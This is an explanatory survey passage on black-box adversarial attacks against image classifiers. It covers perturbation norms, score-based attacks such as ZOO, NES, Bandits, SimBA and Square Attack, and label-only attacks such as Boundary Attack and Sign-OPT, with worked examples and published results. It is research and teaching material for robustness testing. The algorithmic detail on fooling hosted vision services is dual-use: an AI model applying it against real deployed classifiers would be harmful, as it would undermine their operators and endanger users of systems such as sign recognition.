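# Black-box adversarial attacks on vision models, their detection, and the measurement of robustness

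## What a black-box attack on an image classifier is

A black-box attack on an image classifier is a search for a small change to an image that makes the classifier misidentify the object in it. The attacker can use only the classifier's outputs, not its internal parameters, much like a customer of an online vision service who can submit images and read the results but cannot download the model. The attack's success depends on how much the attacker may change the image and how much information each output contains, so most of the field's vocabulary concerns those two quantities.

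### Scores, labels and the margin

An image classifier is a function that takes an image and returns one score per class. The image is a list of numbers, usually scaled to run from 0 to 1, with one number per pixel for greyscale and three (red, green and blue) for colour. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) writes the function as F(x) = y, where x is the image and y is the list of scores, which are never negative and add up to 1. The label is the class with the highest score. The scores look like probabilities, but a model is not guaranteed to be right six times in ten when it returns 0.60.

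Suppose a classifier with three classes receives a photograph of a stop sign and returns 0.60 for "stop", 0.25 for "yield" and 0.15 for "speed limit". The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, which here is 0.60 − 0.25 = 0.35. An attack succeeds when it pushes the margin below zero. If a slight change to the picture moves the scores to 0.50, 0.36 and 0.14, the label is still "stop", but the margin has dropped to 0.14, and an attacker who can read the scores knows that the change helped. A further change might move the scores to 0.41, 0.43 and 0.16, making the margin −0.02 and the label "yield". An attacker who sees only labels would see no difference until the label changed.

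Researchers test attacks mostly on public collections of labelled images, and four of them recur:

- MNIST contains 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 × 28 pixels.
- CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour images of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes, among them airplanes, cats and trucks.
- ImageNet contains more than 14 million hand-labelled photographs, of which attack papers generally use a subset with 1,000 classes.
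- GTSRB, the German traffic-sign benchmark, contains about 52,000 pictures of 43 kinds of sign.

### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model misclassify it. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the standard illustration of a network that correctly labels a picture of a panda but mislabels a second picture that looks identical to the human eye.

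The attacker adds a change δ to an image x, producing the altered image x + δ. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model returns any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model returns a specific wrong label that the attacker chose beforehand. Targeted attacks are harder because fewer labels count as success. On the 1,000-class ImageNet task, only one label does, compared with 999 for an untargeted attack. The difficulty also depends on which target is chosen, and Carlini and Wagner reported results for each attack against a random target, the easiest target and the hardest one. Readers need to know which goal a success rate refers to in order to interpret it.

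Either goal makes sense only if the change leaves the true class alone. Nobody has fooled a classifier by painting over the stop sign. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of black-box attacks, note that the attacks they reviewed take this for granted. Researchers justify the assumption by capping the size of δ. The cap is the perturbation budget, ε, and the rule is ‖δ‖ ≤ ε in a stated norm, that is, a stated way of measuring size. Three norms are common:

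- ℓ∞ is the largest change to any single value in the image.
- ℓ2 is the ordinary straight-line length of δ: square every change, add the squares, take the root.
- ℓ0 is the number of pixels changed, by whatever amount.

A common ℓ∞ budget is 8/255. According to *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so they discard anything finer than 1/255 of the range. A budget of 8/255 therefore allows eight steps up or down. A stored value of 120 may end anywhere from 112 to 128, and a value of 3 anywhere from 0 to 11, since values can't go below 0. The attacker may change every colour of every pixel this much at once.

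A change to an image can be small under one norm and large under another. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and shifting all of them by 8/255 gives a change with an ℓ2 length of 1.74. Turning a single pixel from black to white gives almost the same length, 1.73. Yet an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows only the first change, and an ℓ0 budget of one pixel allows only the second. Carlini and Wagner concede that no such distance metric perfectly measures what people perceive.

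The appropriate value of ε also depends on the dataset. Nearly all MNIST pixels are either ink or blank paper, so Goodfellow and colleagues could use an ℓ∞ budget of 0.25, about eight times 8/255, and people could still read the digits.

### Origins and adversarial training

Adversarial examples are older than modern neural networks. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces them to attacks on simple spam filters in 2004 and credits two groups with independently finding an effective method against neural networks in 2013. One group, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), focused mainly on malware hidden in PDF files in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which first appeared in 2013. The other, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), worked on images and coined the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*.

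Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest ℓ2 change to an image that would produce a chosen label. On MNIST, changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 were enough to bring a network's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, yet about half of them still got the right label. The direction of the change therefore matters far more than its size. They also found that some of the altered images fooled other networks, including ones trained on different images, which later made attacks through a substitute model possible.

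Goodfellow and colleagues offered an explanation that needs only a weighted sum. Suppose a unit multiplies each of n input values by a weight and adds the results. If every input with a positive weight rises by ε and every input with a negative weight falls by ε, the sum grows by ε · m · n, where m is the average absolute value of the weights. With n = 3,072, ε = 8/255 and m = 0.01, the sum grows by about 0.96, although each input changes by only about 0.031. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out in the sum.

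Their attack, the fast gradient sign method, applies this idea to a whole network. It computes the gradient of the network's error with respect to the image. The sign of the gradient shows whether raising or lowering each pixel value increases the error. The attack then moves every value by ε in the direction that increases the error. At ε = 0.25, this single step made one network misclassify 89.4% of the altered MNIST digits.

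The same paper turned the attack into a defence. In adversarial training, the developer generates adversarial examples while the model is learning and trains it to classify them correctly. This cut the error on such digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restated the procedure as a problem with two nested parts:

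min over θ of the average of [ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, y for the correct label and L for the error. The inner part finds the most damaging change within the budget, and the outer part adjusts the parameters to withstand it. To approximate the inner part, they took many small gradient steps, pulling the image back inside the budget after each one. Against the strongest attacks they tried, their networks were 89% accurate on MNIST but only 46% accurate on CIFAR-10. In 2025, NIST still counted adversarial training among the three most resilient kinds of defence. Adversarial training takes a lot of computation and usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images.

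### White-box and black-box access

The fast gradient sign method uses the model's gradient, which can't be computed without the model's parameters. An attacker who has the parameters has white-box access. Developers test against white-box attackers even when they expect none, because white-box access is the worst case. A black-box attacker can see the model's outputs but not its parameters or gradients.

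Researchers use "black-box" more loosely than these definitions suggest. NIST reserves the term for attackers who know almost nothing about how the model was built, and puts those who know, for example, its architecture but not its parameters in a middle category, "gray-box". But many papers that call their attacks black-box give the attacker the target model's training data.

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) carried out the first practical attack on a remotely hosted neural network in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*. They uploaded MNIST digits to MetaMind, an online service that trained a classifier automatically and returned only labels. They used those labels to train a substitute model, altered images to fool it, and sent the altered images to MetaMind, which misclassified 84.24% of them. The same approach produced error rates of 96.19% on a model hosted by Amazon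 and 88.94% on one hosted by Google.

The MetaMind figure was obtained with a large perturbation budget (ε = 0.3, or about 76 of the 255 steps) on a task with ten simple classes. The classifier also misclassified about 5% of ordinary digits. Still, the researchers had seen neither its architecture nor its parameters. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), a second paper from the same year, extended the approach to several other kinds of classifier, such as decision trees and support vector machines.

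### How much each answer reveals

In a query, an attacker sends the target one input and receives an answer. Black-box attacks differ in what that answer contains. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes three cases and gives real products as examples of the two more restricted ones. In the first case, the attacker sees the scores of all classes. In the second, the attacker sees scores for only the top few classes, as with Google's Cloud Vision service, whose scores did not add up to 1. In the third, the attacker sees labels without scores, as in the photo-tagging application Google Photos.

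A score-based attack uses the classifier's scores, while a label-only attack, also called "decision-based" or "hard-label", uses only the predicted class.

Ilyas and colleagues measured what the missing information costs. They ran targeted attacks on an ImageNet classifier with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, about 13 steps out of 255:

| What the attacker sees | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
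| Scores of all classes | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| The top class and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| The top class only | 90% | about 2.7 million |

The attack still worked when the scores were hidden, but it needed more than 200 times as many queries. Ilyas and colleagues cite a commercial image filter that charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500. At that price, the median attack with all scores would cost about $22 per image and the label-only attack about $6,500. The label-only result is based on 100 images, compared with 1,000 for the others, and all three results date from 2018. Attacks now need far fewer queries, typically under 1,000 for recent black-box attacks according to NIST.

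A complete threat model states what an attacker wants, knows and can do. In *GuidedRay* (2026), a label-only attack, the attacker starts from a correctly classified image and receives a target class, a perturbation budget ε and a query budget Q. Each query returns one label. The attacker also has at least one image that the model already assigns to the target class. This image is easy to overlook, but it is data the attacker needs in addition to queries.

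### Sorting attacks by what they assume

Suya and colleagues collected 164 black-box attacks published up to 2023 and sorted them along four axes. The first, query access, is whether the attacker can query the target before sending the final image. The second is feedback, with the same three levels as above. The other two are the quality and quantity of the data the attacker starts with. Quality is how much that data overlaps with the target's training data (not at all, partly or completely), and quantity is whether there is enough of it to train a useful model.

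Feedback matters only to attackers who can send queries, so the axes combine into a grid of 24 cells. Half of them were empty:

| Attacker's own data | No queries | Label only | Top few scores | All scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No overlap, too little to train on | attacks exist | attacks exist | one attack | attacks exist |
| No overlap, ample | none | none | none | none |
| Partial overlap, too little | attacks exist | none | none | attacks exist |
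| Partial overlap, ample | none | none | none | none |
| Complete overlap, too little | attacks exist | attacks exist | none | attacks exist |
| Complete overlap, ample | attacks exist | attacks exist | none | attacks exist |

Attacks that use no data go in the top row by convention. For attacks that rely on a ready-made model from the internet, the row depends on the data that model was trained on.

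The surveyed attacks leave gaps in realistic settings. An attacker can easily download many images that somewhat resemble a company's private training data but can rarely obtain the data itself, yet no attack in the survey assumed ample data that overlapped only partly, or not at all, with the training data. Commercial services commonly return the top few scores, but only the 2018 attack by Ilyas and colleagues was designed for that case.

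A model can still be attacked in a setting whose cell is empty, because the attacker can ignore the extra information and run a method designed for someone with less. Suya and colleagues tried to improve on this in the top-scores column. They adapted a strong score-based method to use only the single top score. It clearly beat the 2018 attack, but it mostly lost to a label-only attack, which ignores the score. At a limit of 10,000 queries, the best label-only attack succeeded about 20% of the time, while attacks with access to every score succeeded almost always. An attack that uses the top score should perform somewhere between the two, but by 2023 nobody had worked out how to use that score well.

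## Attacks that use confidence scores

A score-based attack tries to lower the margin. The attacker alters the image, reads the scores and uses the change in the margin to choose the next alteration. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026), which proposes a way to stop such attacks, describes this loop as running until the margin falls below zero or the query budget runs out. Attackers commonly choose the next alteration by gradient estimation or random search. Gradient estimation uses score differences to estimate which way to move each pixel, while random search tries changes and keeps those that lower the margin. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) still sorts attacks into these two families, although both now need far fewer queries than they did in 2017.

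### Measuring the gradient pixel by pixel

The gradient of the margin is a list with one number per pixel value, giving the rate at which the margin rises when that value rises. An attacker without the model's parameters can still measure each number. The attacker raises one value slightly and queries the model, lowers it slightly and queries again, then divides the difference between the two answers by the distance between the two inputs:

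g_i ≈ [f(x + h·e_i) − f(x − h·e_i)] / 2h

Here f is the quantity the attacker wants to lower, h is a small step, and e_i is the vector with 1 at position i and 0 everywhere else. *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) introduced an attack that uses this formula with h = 0.0001. The name stands for "zeroth order optimization", meaning optimisation that uses only a function's values, not its derivatives.

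The formula requires many queries for photographs. Many ImageNet classifiers take images of 224 × 224 pixels in three colours, or 150,528 values. At two queries per value, one full gradient takes 301,056 queries, and an attack with 100 gradient steps would need about 30 million. Inception-v3, the network that Chen and colleagues attacked, takes images of 299 × 299 pixels and would need 536,406 queries per gradient.

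ZOO therefore picks 128 values at random, measures the gradient for only those, adjusts them, and then picks another 128. For large images, it also searches for a coarse perturbation of 32 × 32 pixels and enlarges it to full size, which leaves 3,072 values to adjust. If progress stalls, it moves to a finer grid and concentrates on the regions where it has made the largest changes.

ZOO also works with the logarithm of each score, because a well-trained network often gives nearly all of the score to one class. If the second-highest score rises from 0.0001 to 0.0002, the margin between the top two scores barely changes, but the logarithm of the second-highest score rises by 0.69, which is easy to detect.

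ZOO minimises ‖x − x₀‖² + c·f, where x₀ is the original image and c weights the attack loss f against the size of the change, so it has no fixed perturbation budget. On CIFAR-10, all its untargeted attacks succeeded, with an average ℓ2 change of 0.200, close to the 0.180 of Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack. It fooled Inception-v3 on 88.9% of 150 images within 1,500 rounds, or 384,000 queries, per image. The average change was about three times that of the white-box attack.

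Targeted attacks need many more queries. In one deliberately hard test, Chen and colleagues made a model label a picture of a bagel as a "grand piano". The attack first succeeded in round 15,227, after about 3.9 million queries.

### Measuring along random directions

Ilyas and colleagues cut the cost by moving all the pixels at once. Their attack, which the literature calls NES after the "natural evolution strategies" it borrows from, draws n random directions u_1 to u_n. Each direction is a list of random numbers from the standard normal distribution, one per pixel value. The estimate of the gradient is

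g ≈ (1 / 2nσ) · Σ [f(x + σ·u_i) − f(x − σ·u_i)] · u_i

where σ is a small step. Each bracket measures how steeply f rises along one direction, and multiplying by u_i turns that slope back into a list with one number per pixel. Over many directions the errors tend to cancel. The attacker queries each direction together with its exact opposite because the subtraction removes f(x) itself, which is much larger than the differences that matter.

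An image with two grey pixels is enough to follow the calculation. Both pixels start at 0.50, and near that point the margin is

0.25 + 2·(p − 0.50) − (q − 0.50)

where p and q are the pixel values. The true gradient is (2, −1), but the attacker doesn't know this. With σ = 0.01, suppose the attacker draws two directions:

| Direction u | Margin at x + σu | Margin at x − σu | Slope | Slope × u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
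| (1.2, 0.5) | 0.269 | 0.231 | 1.9 | (2.28, 0.95) |
| (−0.3, 1.0) | 0.234 | 0.266 | −1.6 | (0.48, −1.60) |

The average of the last column is (1.38, −0.325), which has the wrong sizes but the right sign for both pixels. The direction (1.2, 0.5) alone would have given the wrong sign for the second pixel.

The attacker now takes a projected step:

x ← clip(x − η · sign(g))

Each pixel value moves by η in the direction that lowers the margin, and the clip brings any value more than ε from its original back to that limit. With η = 0.05, the pixels become 0.45 and 0.55, and the margin drops to 0.10. After four more queries and a second step in the same direction, the pixels are 0.40 and 0.60 and the margin is −0.05, so the attack has succeeded. If ε is 0.10, the clip would prevent further steps in that direction from changing either pixel.

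With two pixels, this method saves no queries, since measuring each pixel separately would also take four and would give the exact gradient. It does save queries on photographs, because Ilyas and colleagues used 50 queries for each estimate regardless of image size. Their median targeted attack took 11,550 queries, enough for 231 steps at that rate. They reported using two to three orders of magnitude fewer queries than earlier gradient-estimation attacks such as ZOO, but the comparison is loose because ZOO limits the change to the image in a different norm.

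### How the Bandits attack saves queries

The attack works even though fifty queries give very little information about a gradient with 268,203 entries. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) measured how poor an estimate can be and still work. They gave an attack the correct gradient sign for a random 20% of the pixel values and random signs for the rest, so about 60% of the signs were right. A single step with ε = 0.05 still made the network misclassify more than 60% of the images.

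They also proved that the NES estimate is nearly the same as the least-squares estimate, which is the best available to an attacker who knows nothing about the gradient in advance. Any further saving therefore has to come from knowing something in advance, and they found two regularities to exploit:

- Successive steps have similar gradients. The cosine similarity between one step's gradient and the next was typically about 0.9, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation.
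- Neighbouring pixels have similar gradients. Averaging the gradient over square tiles left it pointing in much the same direction. With tiles of 4 × 4 pixels, a 224 × 224 image has 9,408 values to estimate instead of 150,528.

Their attack, called Bandits after a branch of optimisation theory, keeps a running guess v of the best direction. At each step it draws a random direction u and queries the model twice, once with the image moved along v plus a little of u and once along v minus a little of u. If adding u lowers the margin more, v shifts towards u, and otherwise it shifts away. The image then moves along v. Two queries per step are enough because the attack refines its previous estimate, whereas NES starts a new one every time. To use the similarity between neighbours, the attack stores v at tile resolution and enlarges it before each query.

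On Inception-v3, with a limit of 10,000 queries and an ℓ∞ budget, NES failed on 22.2% of images and Bandits on 4.6%. Successful attacks took an average of 1,735 queries with NES and 1,117 with Bandits. These averages understate the gain because the Bandits figure includes harder images on which NES failed. On the images where NES succeeded, Bandits averaged 703 queries. Without the tiles it averaged 1,214, still fewer than NES, so both regularities contributed.

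### SimBA: one direction, one test

Random search does not use the gradient. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) introduced SimBA, which starts with a list of directions at right angles to one another. It picks an unused direction at random, adds a small step along it and queries the model. If the score of the correct class falls, SimBA keeps the step. Otherwise it tries the same step in the opposite direction, and if that fails too, it drops the direction. Each direction takes one or two queries.

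Because the directions are at right angles, the total change after T steps of size s has a squared ℓ2 length of at most T·s², as *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) explains. For example, 625 accepted steps of size 0.2 produce a change of length 5.

The simplest directions are single pixel values. SimBA can also use low-frequency waves from the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which describes an image as a sum of waves, from broad bands of light and dark to fine ripples. Low-frequency noise is more likely to fool a classifier. *Attacking deep networks with surrogate-based adversarial black-box methods is easy* (2022) tried to improve on these waves with directions computed from the gradients of many images. The gradient-based directions easily beat single pixels but only matched the waves, which suggests that no fixed list of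 directions would work much better for SimBA.

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) criticizes SimBA for taking small steps and for being unable to undo a poor step later, because no other direction overlaps with that step.

### Square Attack

Square Attack also keeps or rejects random changes, but it uses the full perturbation budget from the first query. The ℓ∞ version works as follows:

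1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, shift each colour by either +ε or −ε, chosen at random.
2. Choose a square at a random position. Inside it, reset each colour to its original value plus ε or minus ε, with one random sign per colour for the whole square.
3. Cut off any value below 0 or above 1, and query the model.
4. Keep the new square if the margin has fallen. Otherwise go back to the previous image.
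5. Repeat from step 2 until the margin is below zero or the query budget runs out.

The squares shrink on a fixed schedule, so the attack makes coarse improvements early and fine corrections later. Each square initially covers 5% of the image, which is 50 pixels on a side for a 224 × 224 image. With a budget of 10,000 queries, the attack halves the area after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 steps. The side falls to 35 pixels, then 25, 18 and so on, down to 3.

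Andriushchenko and colleagues chose squares to suit the first layer of a convolutional network, which applies filters to small windows of the image, often 3 × 3 pixels. A change can affect a filter's output most when it fills the whole window. A 6 × 6 square contains 16 complete 3 × 3 windows. A 3 × 12 rectangle has the same area but contains only 10, and 36 scattered pixels may contain none.

They tested these choices on ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier, with ε = 0.05. The full attack needed a mean of 73 queries. When they changed the same number of pixels at random positions with independent signs, the mean rose to 401. Squares with an independent sign for every value took 153. For this variant, they also proved that the search approaches a point where the gradient is zero, provided the function is smooth and the size of the change is unlimited. Replacing the stripes with random noise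 raised the full attack's mean from 73 to 91 and its median from 11 to 26.

The ℓ2 version needs a different update because the ℓ2 limit applies to all the pixels together. It picks two windows, erases the existing change in one, and strengthens the change in the other by just enough to keep the total ℓ2 norm at ε.

The paper compared Square Attack with earlier methods on 1,000 ImageNet images, for untargeted attacks with a limit of 10,000 queries. Each cell gives the mean number of queries in successful attacks, with the failure rate in brackets:

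| Budget | Attack | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.05 | Bandits | 957 (3.4%) | 727 (1.4%) | 394 (2.0%) |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.05 | SignHunter | 471 (1.0%) | 129 (0.1%) | 95 (0.3%) |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.05 | Square Attack | 197 (0.3%) | 73 (0.0%) | 31 (0.0%) |
| ℓ2, ε = 5 | Bandits | 1,486 (9.8%) | 939 (6.8%) | 511 (10.2%) |
| ℓ2, ε = 5 | SimBA with cosine waves | 651 (35.5%) | 582 (12.7%) | 452 (7.9%) |
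| ℓ2, ε = 5 | Square Attack | 1,100 (7.1%) | 616 (0.7%) | 377 (0.8%) |

SignHunter searches directly for the signs of the gradient. It flips them in large blocks, then in smaller ones, and keeps each flip that increases the model's loss.

Under the ℓ∞ budget, Square Attack needed a median of one query on VGG-16, so the stripes alone were enough for at least half of its successes. On the Inception-v3 images where Bandits, SimBA and Square Attack all succeeded, Square Attack averaged 352 queries and SimBA 647. SimBA seems to need fewer queries overall on that model only because it failed on more than a third of the images. Square Attack later became one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, a standard test of robustness.

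### Attacks that change few pixels

Other random-search attacks limit how many pixels change but let each one change by any amount. In *Sparse-RS*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) used one framework to attack with scattered pixels under an ℓ0 budget, a solid patch, or a frame around the edge of the image. On 224 × 224 images, they reported very high untargeted success with 20 × 20 pixel patches (0.8% of the image) and with frames two pixels wide (3.5%). Their ℓ0 attack outperformed both black-box and white-box attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

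*STROKE* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) covers small parts of the image with strokes, which are thin rectangles that look like scratches. Each stroke has a position, an angle, a length, a width and a colour. The attack samples 25 random strokes at a time and adds the one that most reduces the score of the original class. Once the strokes cover about 1% or 2% of the image, the attack stops adding them and instead removes one at a time, tries 25 replacements and accepts those that lower the score further. In untargeted attacks each stroke is 24 pixels long and one or two pixels wide, so about 21 of the one-pixel-wide strokes cover 1% of a 224 × 224 image.

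With coverage set to 1% and a limit of 10,000 queries, untargeted attacks on 500 ImageNet images gave these success rates and mean queries:

| Attack | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| STROKE | 92.8%, 1,469 | 100%, 231 | 95.8%, 1,106 |
| IMPACT (2025) | 90.0%, 1,518 | 94.6%, 1,310 | 88.4%, 1,652 |
| Patch version of Sparse-RS | 88.2%, 1,990 | 92.4%, 1,562 | 86.2%, 2,175 |

IMPACT evolves irregular patches made of several pieces. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, a network that divides the image into tiles and does not rely on convolutional filters. The mean query counts here include each failed attack as 10,000 queries, so they cannot be compared with those in the Square Attack table, which exclude failures.

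STROKE has only a small advantage in success rate on ResNet-50, and IMPACT did better in targeted attacks on that network (38.4% against 31.8%). STROKE is much faster, however. In a separate test at 2% coverage, it took 0.22 seconds per image, while IMPACT took 22.53. The coverage figures are a looser limit than an ε, because the attack switches phases based on the average coverage of a whole batch, so the strokes on a single image can exceed 1%. The strokes are also plainly visible.

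### Why the two families suit different goals

Suya and colleagues observe that, on neural networks, gradient estimation does better when the attacker wants the smallest possible change, while methods without gradients tend to do better under a fixed budget, especially in ℓ∞. Much of the difference is due to what the attacker needs to know about each pixel.

An ℓ∞ budget limits each pixel value separately, so changing one value by less than ε doesn't allow a larger change to another. Successful perturbations therefore usually shift nearly every value by the full ε, and the attacker only has to find the signs. Random search suits this problem because every image that Square Attack submits already uses the full budget and could be the final answer, and large changes have a visible effect on the scores. NES, by contrast, uses 50 queries to test tiny changes before each step.

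To find the smallest ℓ2 change, the attacker also needs to know how much each pixel affects the margin. In the two-pixel example, the margin is twice as sensitive to the first pixel as to the second. The shortest change that brings the margin to zero is (−0.10, +0.05), which has a length of 0.112. Changing each pixel by 0.083 in the same directions also brings the margin to zero, but has a length of 0.118.

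The gap is small with two pixels but can be large in a photograph. Suppose that only 100 of 10,000 values affect the margin, all equally. An attacker who moves all 10,000 values by the same amount makes a change ten times as long as one who moves only those 100 by that amount. A gradient estimate shows roughly how much each value affects the margin relative to the others, while accepting or rejecting a square reveals only whether changing the whole square helped.

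The methods also stop at different points. Square Attack stops as soon as the margin is negative, with its perturbation still at full size. ZOO continues after its first success and uses the remaining queries to make the perturbation smaller.

### Learned policies

*Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach, 2026) presents RIBA, an attack that uses fewer queries by doing more computation on the attacker's own machine. RIBA trains two small models from scratch for each image. The actor stores a mean and a spread for each value of the perturbation and samples perturbations from them. The critic, a network with one hidden layer of six units, predicts how well a given perturbation will work.

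After each query, RIBA stores the perturbation with its result, updates the critic 40 times on the stored results, and updates the actor 120 times to produce perturbations that the critic rates highly. None of these updates requires a query. The critic is a local model, so the attacker can compute its gradient directly.

Krone and colleagues compared RIBA with the older attacks under a limit of 10,000 queries. The table gives mean and median queries for successful attacks:

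| Target | ε (ℓ∞) | SimBA | Square Attack | RIBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 233, 116 | 147, 67 | 107, 50 |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | 0.05 | 1,567, 1,021 | 221, 31 | 239, 66 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.05 | 1,154, 690 | 204, 102 | 311, 79 |

RIBA and Square Attack both succeeded on at least 99% of the images for every target. RIBA was clearly better on CIFAR-10. Results on ImageNet were mixed, and on the transformer RIBA had a lower median query count but a mean about 50% higher. Krone and colleagues suggest that Square Attack's stripes help less on a transformer because they were developed for convolutional networks. On the hardest 5% of images for Inception-v3, RIBA averaged 2,069 queries, compared with 2,779 for Square Attack.

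Much of RIBA's efficiency comes from taking the logarithm of the confidence scores, a step ZOO introduced nine years earlier. Without it, the mean number of queries on CIFAR-10 rose from 107 to 579.

Adversarial training still stopped most of the attacks. Against a strong adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10, RIBA succeeded on 18 of 100 images at ε = 8/255. A white-box gradient attack with 10,000 steps also succeeded on 18%.

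### Attacks inside a diffusion model

A diffusion model generates images by starting from noise and removing it in steps. It usually works on a compressed version of the image, called a latent. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) runs score-based attacks on the latent instead of the pixels. The attack partly turns the original image into noise, and the diffusion model then restores it in five steps. Before the first step and after each one, a score-based attack adjusts the latent to raise the classifier's score for whichever wrong class currently ranks highest. The remaining steps smooth the adjustment into natural-looking detail.

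They tested six existing attacks in this way on 1,000 images and eleven ImageNet classifiers, with at most 720 queries per image. The classifiers were 89.4% accurate on the original images. After the attacks, their average accuracy was:

| Attack on the latent | Remaining accuracy |
|---|---|
| ZOsignSGD | 12.1% |
| NES | 12.6% |
| SignHunter | 14.3% |
| Bandits | 16.7% |
| Square Attack | 24.1% |
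| SimBA | 70.8% |

ZOsignSGD resembles NES but compares each random perturbation with the unaltered input instead of with the opposite perturbation. Both methods beat Square Attack when perturbing the latent, although Square Attack usually beats them on pixels and each attack call still had a fixed ℓ∞ budget on the latent. Chen and colleagues attribute this result to how much of the latent each query alters. The most successful attacks alter all of it at once, while Square Attack alters one region and SimBA a single value. Random search under a fixed ℓ∞ budget therefore seems to have an advantage only on pixels.

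The budget of 0.1 applies to each adjustment of the latent, and nothing limits how much the pixels may change, so these figures can't be compared with success rates at ε = 0.05. Chen and colleagues use image quality, measured by FID, in place of a norm. FID compares the statistics of a set of images with those of reference images, and lower is better. The original images scored 57.8 and the ZOsignSGD images 59.6. When Chen and colleagues also steered the diffusion model towards the class the classifier ranked second, accuracy fell to 6.1%, but FID rose to 67.4.

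They also attacked four adversarially trained classifiers using ZOsignSGD with the same 720 queries but without the steering, and average accuracy fell from 83.2% to 9.6%. Developers usually adversarially train models against small pixel changes, but this attack can make larger ones.

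## Attacks that see only the predicted label

Most small changes to an image don't change its label, so an attacker who sees only labels can't tell whether a change has reduced the margin. The attacker can still measure how far the image must move before the label changes, and most label-only attacks work by reducing that distance. Some services reveal only a label by design. Suya and colleagues give the example of a face-recognition tool that answers only "match" or "mismatch".

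### Finding the boundary by bisection

The decision boundary is the surface where the margin is zero. The classifier returns the correct label on one side and a wrong label on the other, so a straight line from the original image to any misclassified image must cross it. The attacker queries the midpoint of this line to find a half that contains a crossing, keeps that half, and repeats until the remaining segment is short enough.

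The two-pixel image from the previous section illustrates the procedure. Both pixels are 0.50, and the margin is 0.25 + 2·(p − 0.50) − (q − 0.50), but the attacker can no longer see it. Suppose the attacker knows that the classifier mislabels the image (0, 1). Querying points on the line from the original to (0, 1) shows that the classifier mislabels those one half and one quarter of the way along, but correctly labels the one at one eighth. After these three queries, the attacker knows that the line crosses the decision boundary between one eighth and one quarter of the way. The crossing is at one sixth, where the pixels are 0.417 and 0.583 and the ℓ2 distance from the original is 0.118.

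Each query halves the interval, so extra precision is cheap. For a line of length 1:

| Precision | Queries |
|---|---|
| 1/255, one step of a stored pixel value | 8 |
| 0.001 | 10 |
| 0.00001 | 17 |

If the line crosses the boundary several times, bisection finds one of the crossings but not necessarily the nearest.

The attacker also needs a misclassified image to start from. An untargeted attack can add random noise until the label changes, and a targeted attack can use a picture of the target class. Both starting images usually lie far outside any reasonable perturbation budget. These attacks therefore start with a perturbation that works but is too large, then shrink it. Square Attack instead searches within the budget for a perturbation that works.

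### The Boundary Attack

*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017), by Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, introduced the Boundary Attack, the first effective label-only attack for complex natural images. The attack is a random walk that starts from a misclassified image. At each step, it proposes a small random move combined with a small step towards the original image. If the new image is still misclassified, the attack accepts the move. Otherwise, it keeps the current image and tries another move. It adjusts the step sizes during the walk. Over many steps, the image moves along the decision boundary towards the original.

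The final perturbations were about as small as those of gradient-based attacks, but the walk takes many queries. Each rejected move gives some information about where the boundary lies, which the attack doesn't use when it draws the next move.

### OPT and Sign-OPT: distance as a function of direction

OPT replaces the walk with an optimisation problem. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), who build on it in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, write its objective as

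f(θ) = the smallest λ > 0 for which x + λ·θ/‖θ‖ is misclassified

Here x is the original image and θ is a direction. The attacker looks for the direction that minimizes f. The classifier returns only labels, but f usually changes gradually with θ, so the attacker can estimate the gradient of f from differences in its values, as score-based attacks do with the margin. However, computing each value of f requires a bisection.

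Sign-OPT avoids most of these bisections. To test a random direction u, it turns θ slightly towards u and queries the single point at distance f(θ) in the new direction. The boundary is nearer in that direction if the point is misclassified, and farther away if it is correctly classified. Sign-OPT gives each u a plus or minus sign accordingly and averages the results. At ten queries per bisection, testing 200 directions would take OPT about 2,000 queries and Sign-OPT 200. However, each Sign-OPT query shows only whether the turn helped, not by how much.

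### HopSkipJump

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, also used one label per random probe, but placed the probes around a point on the boundary. Their attack has untargeted and targeted versions for both ℓ2 and ℓ∞. It repeats three steps:

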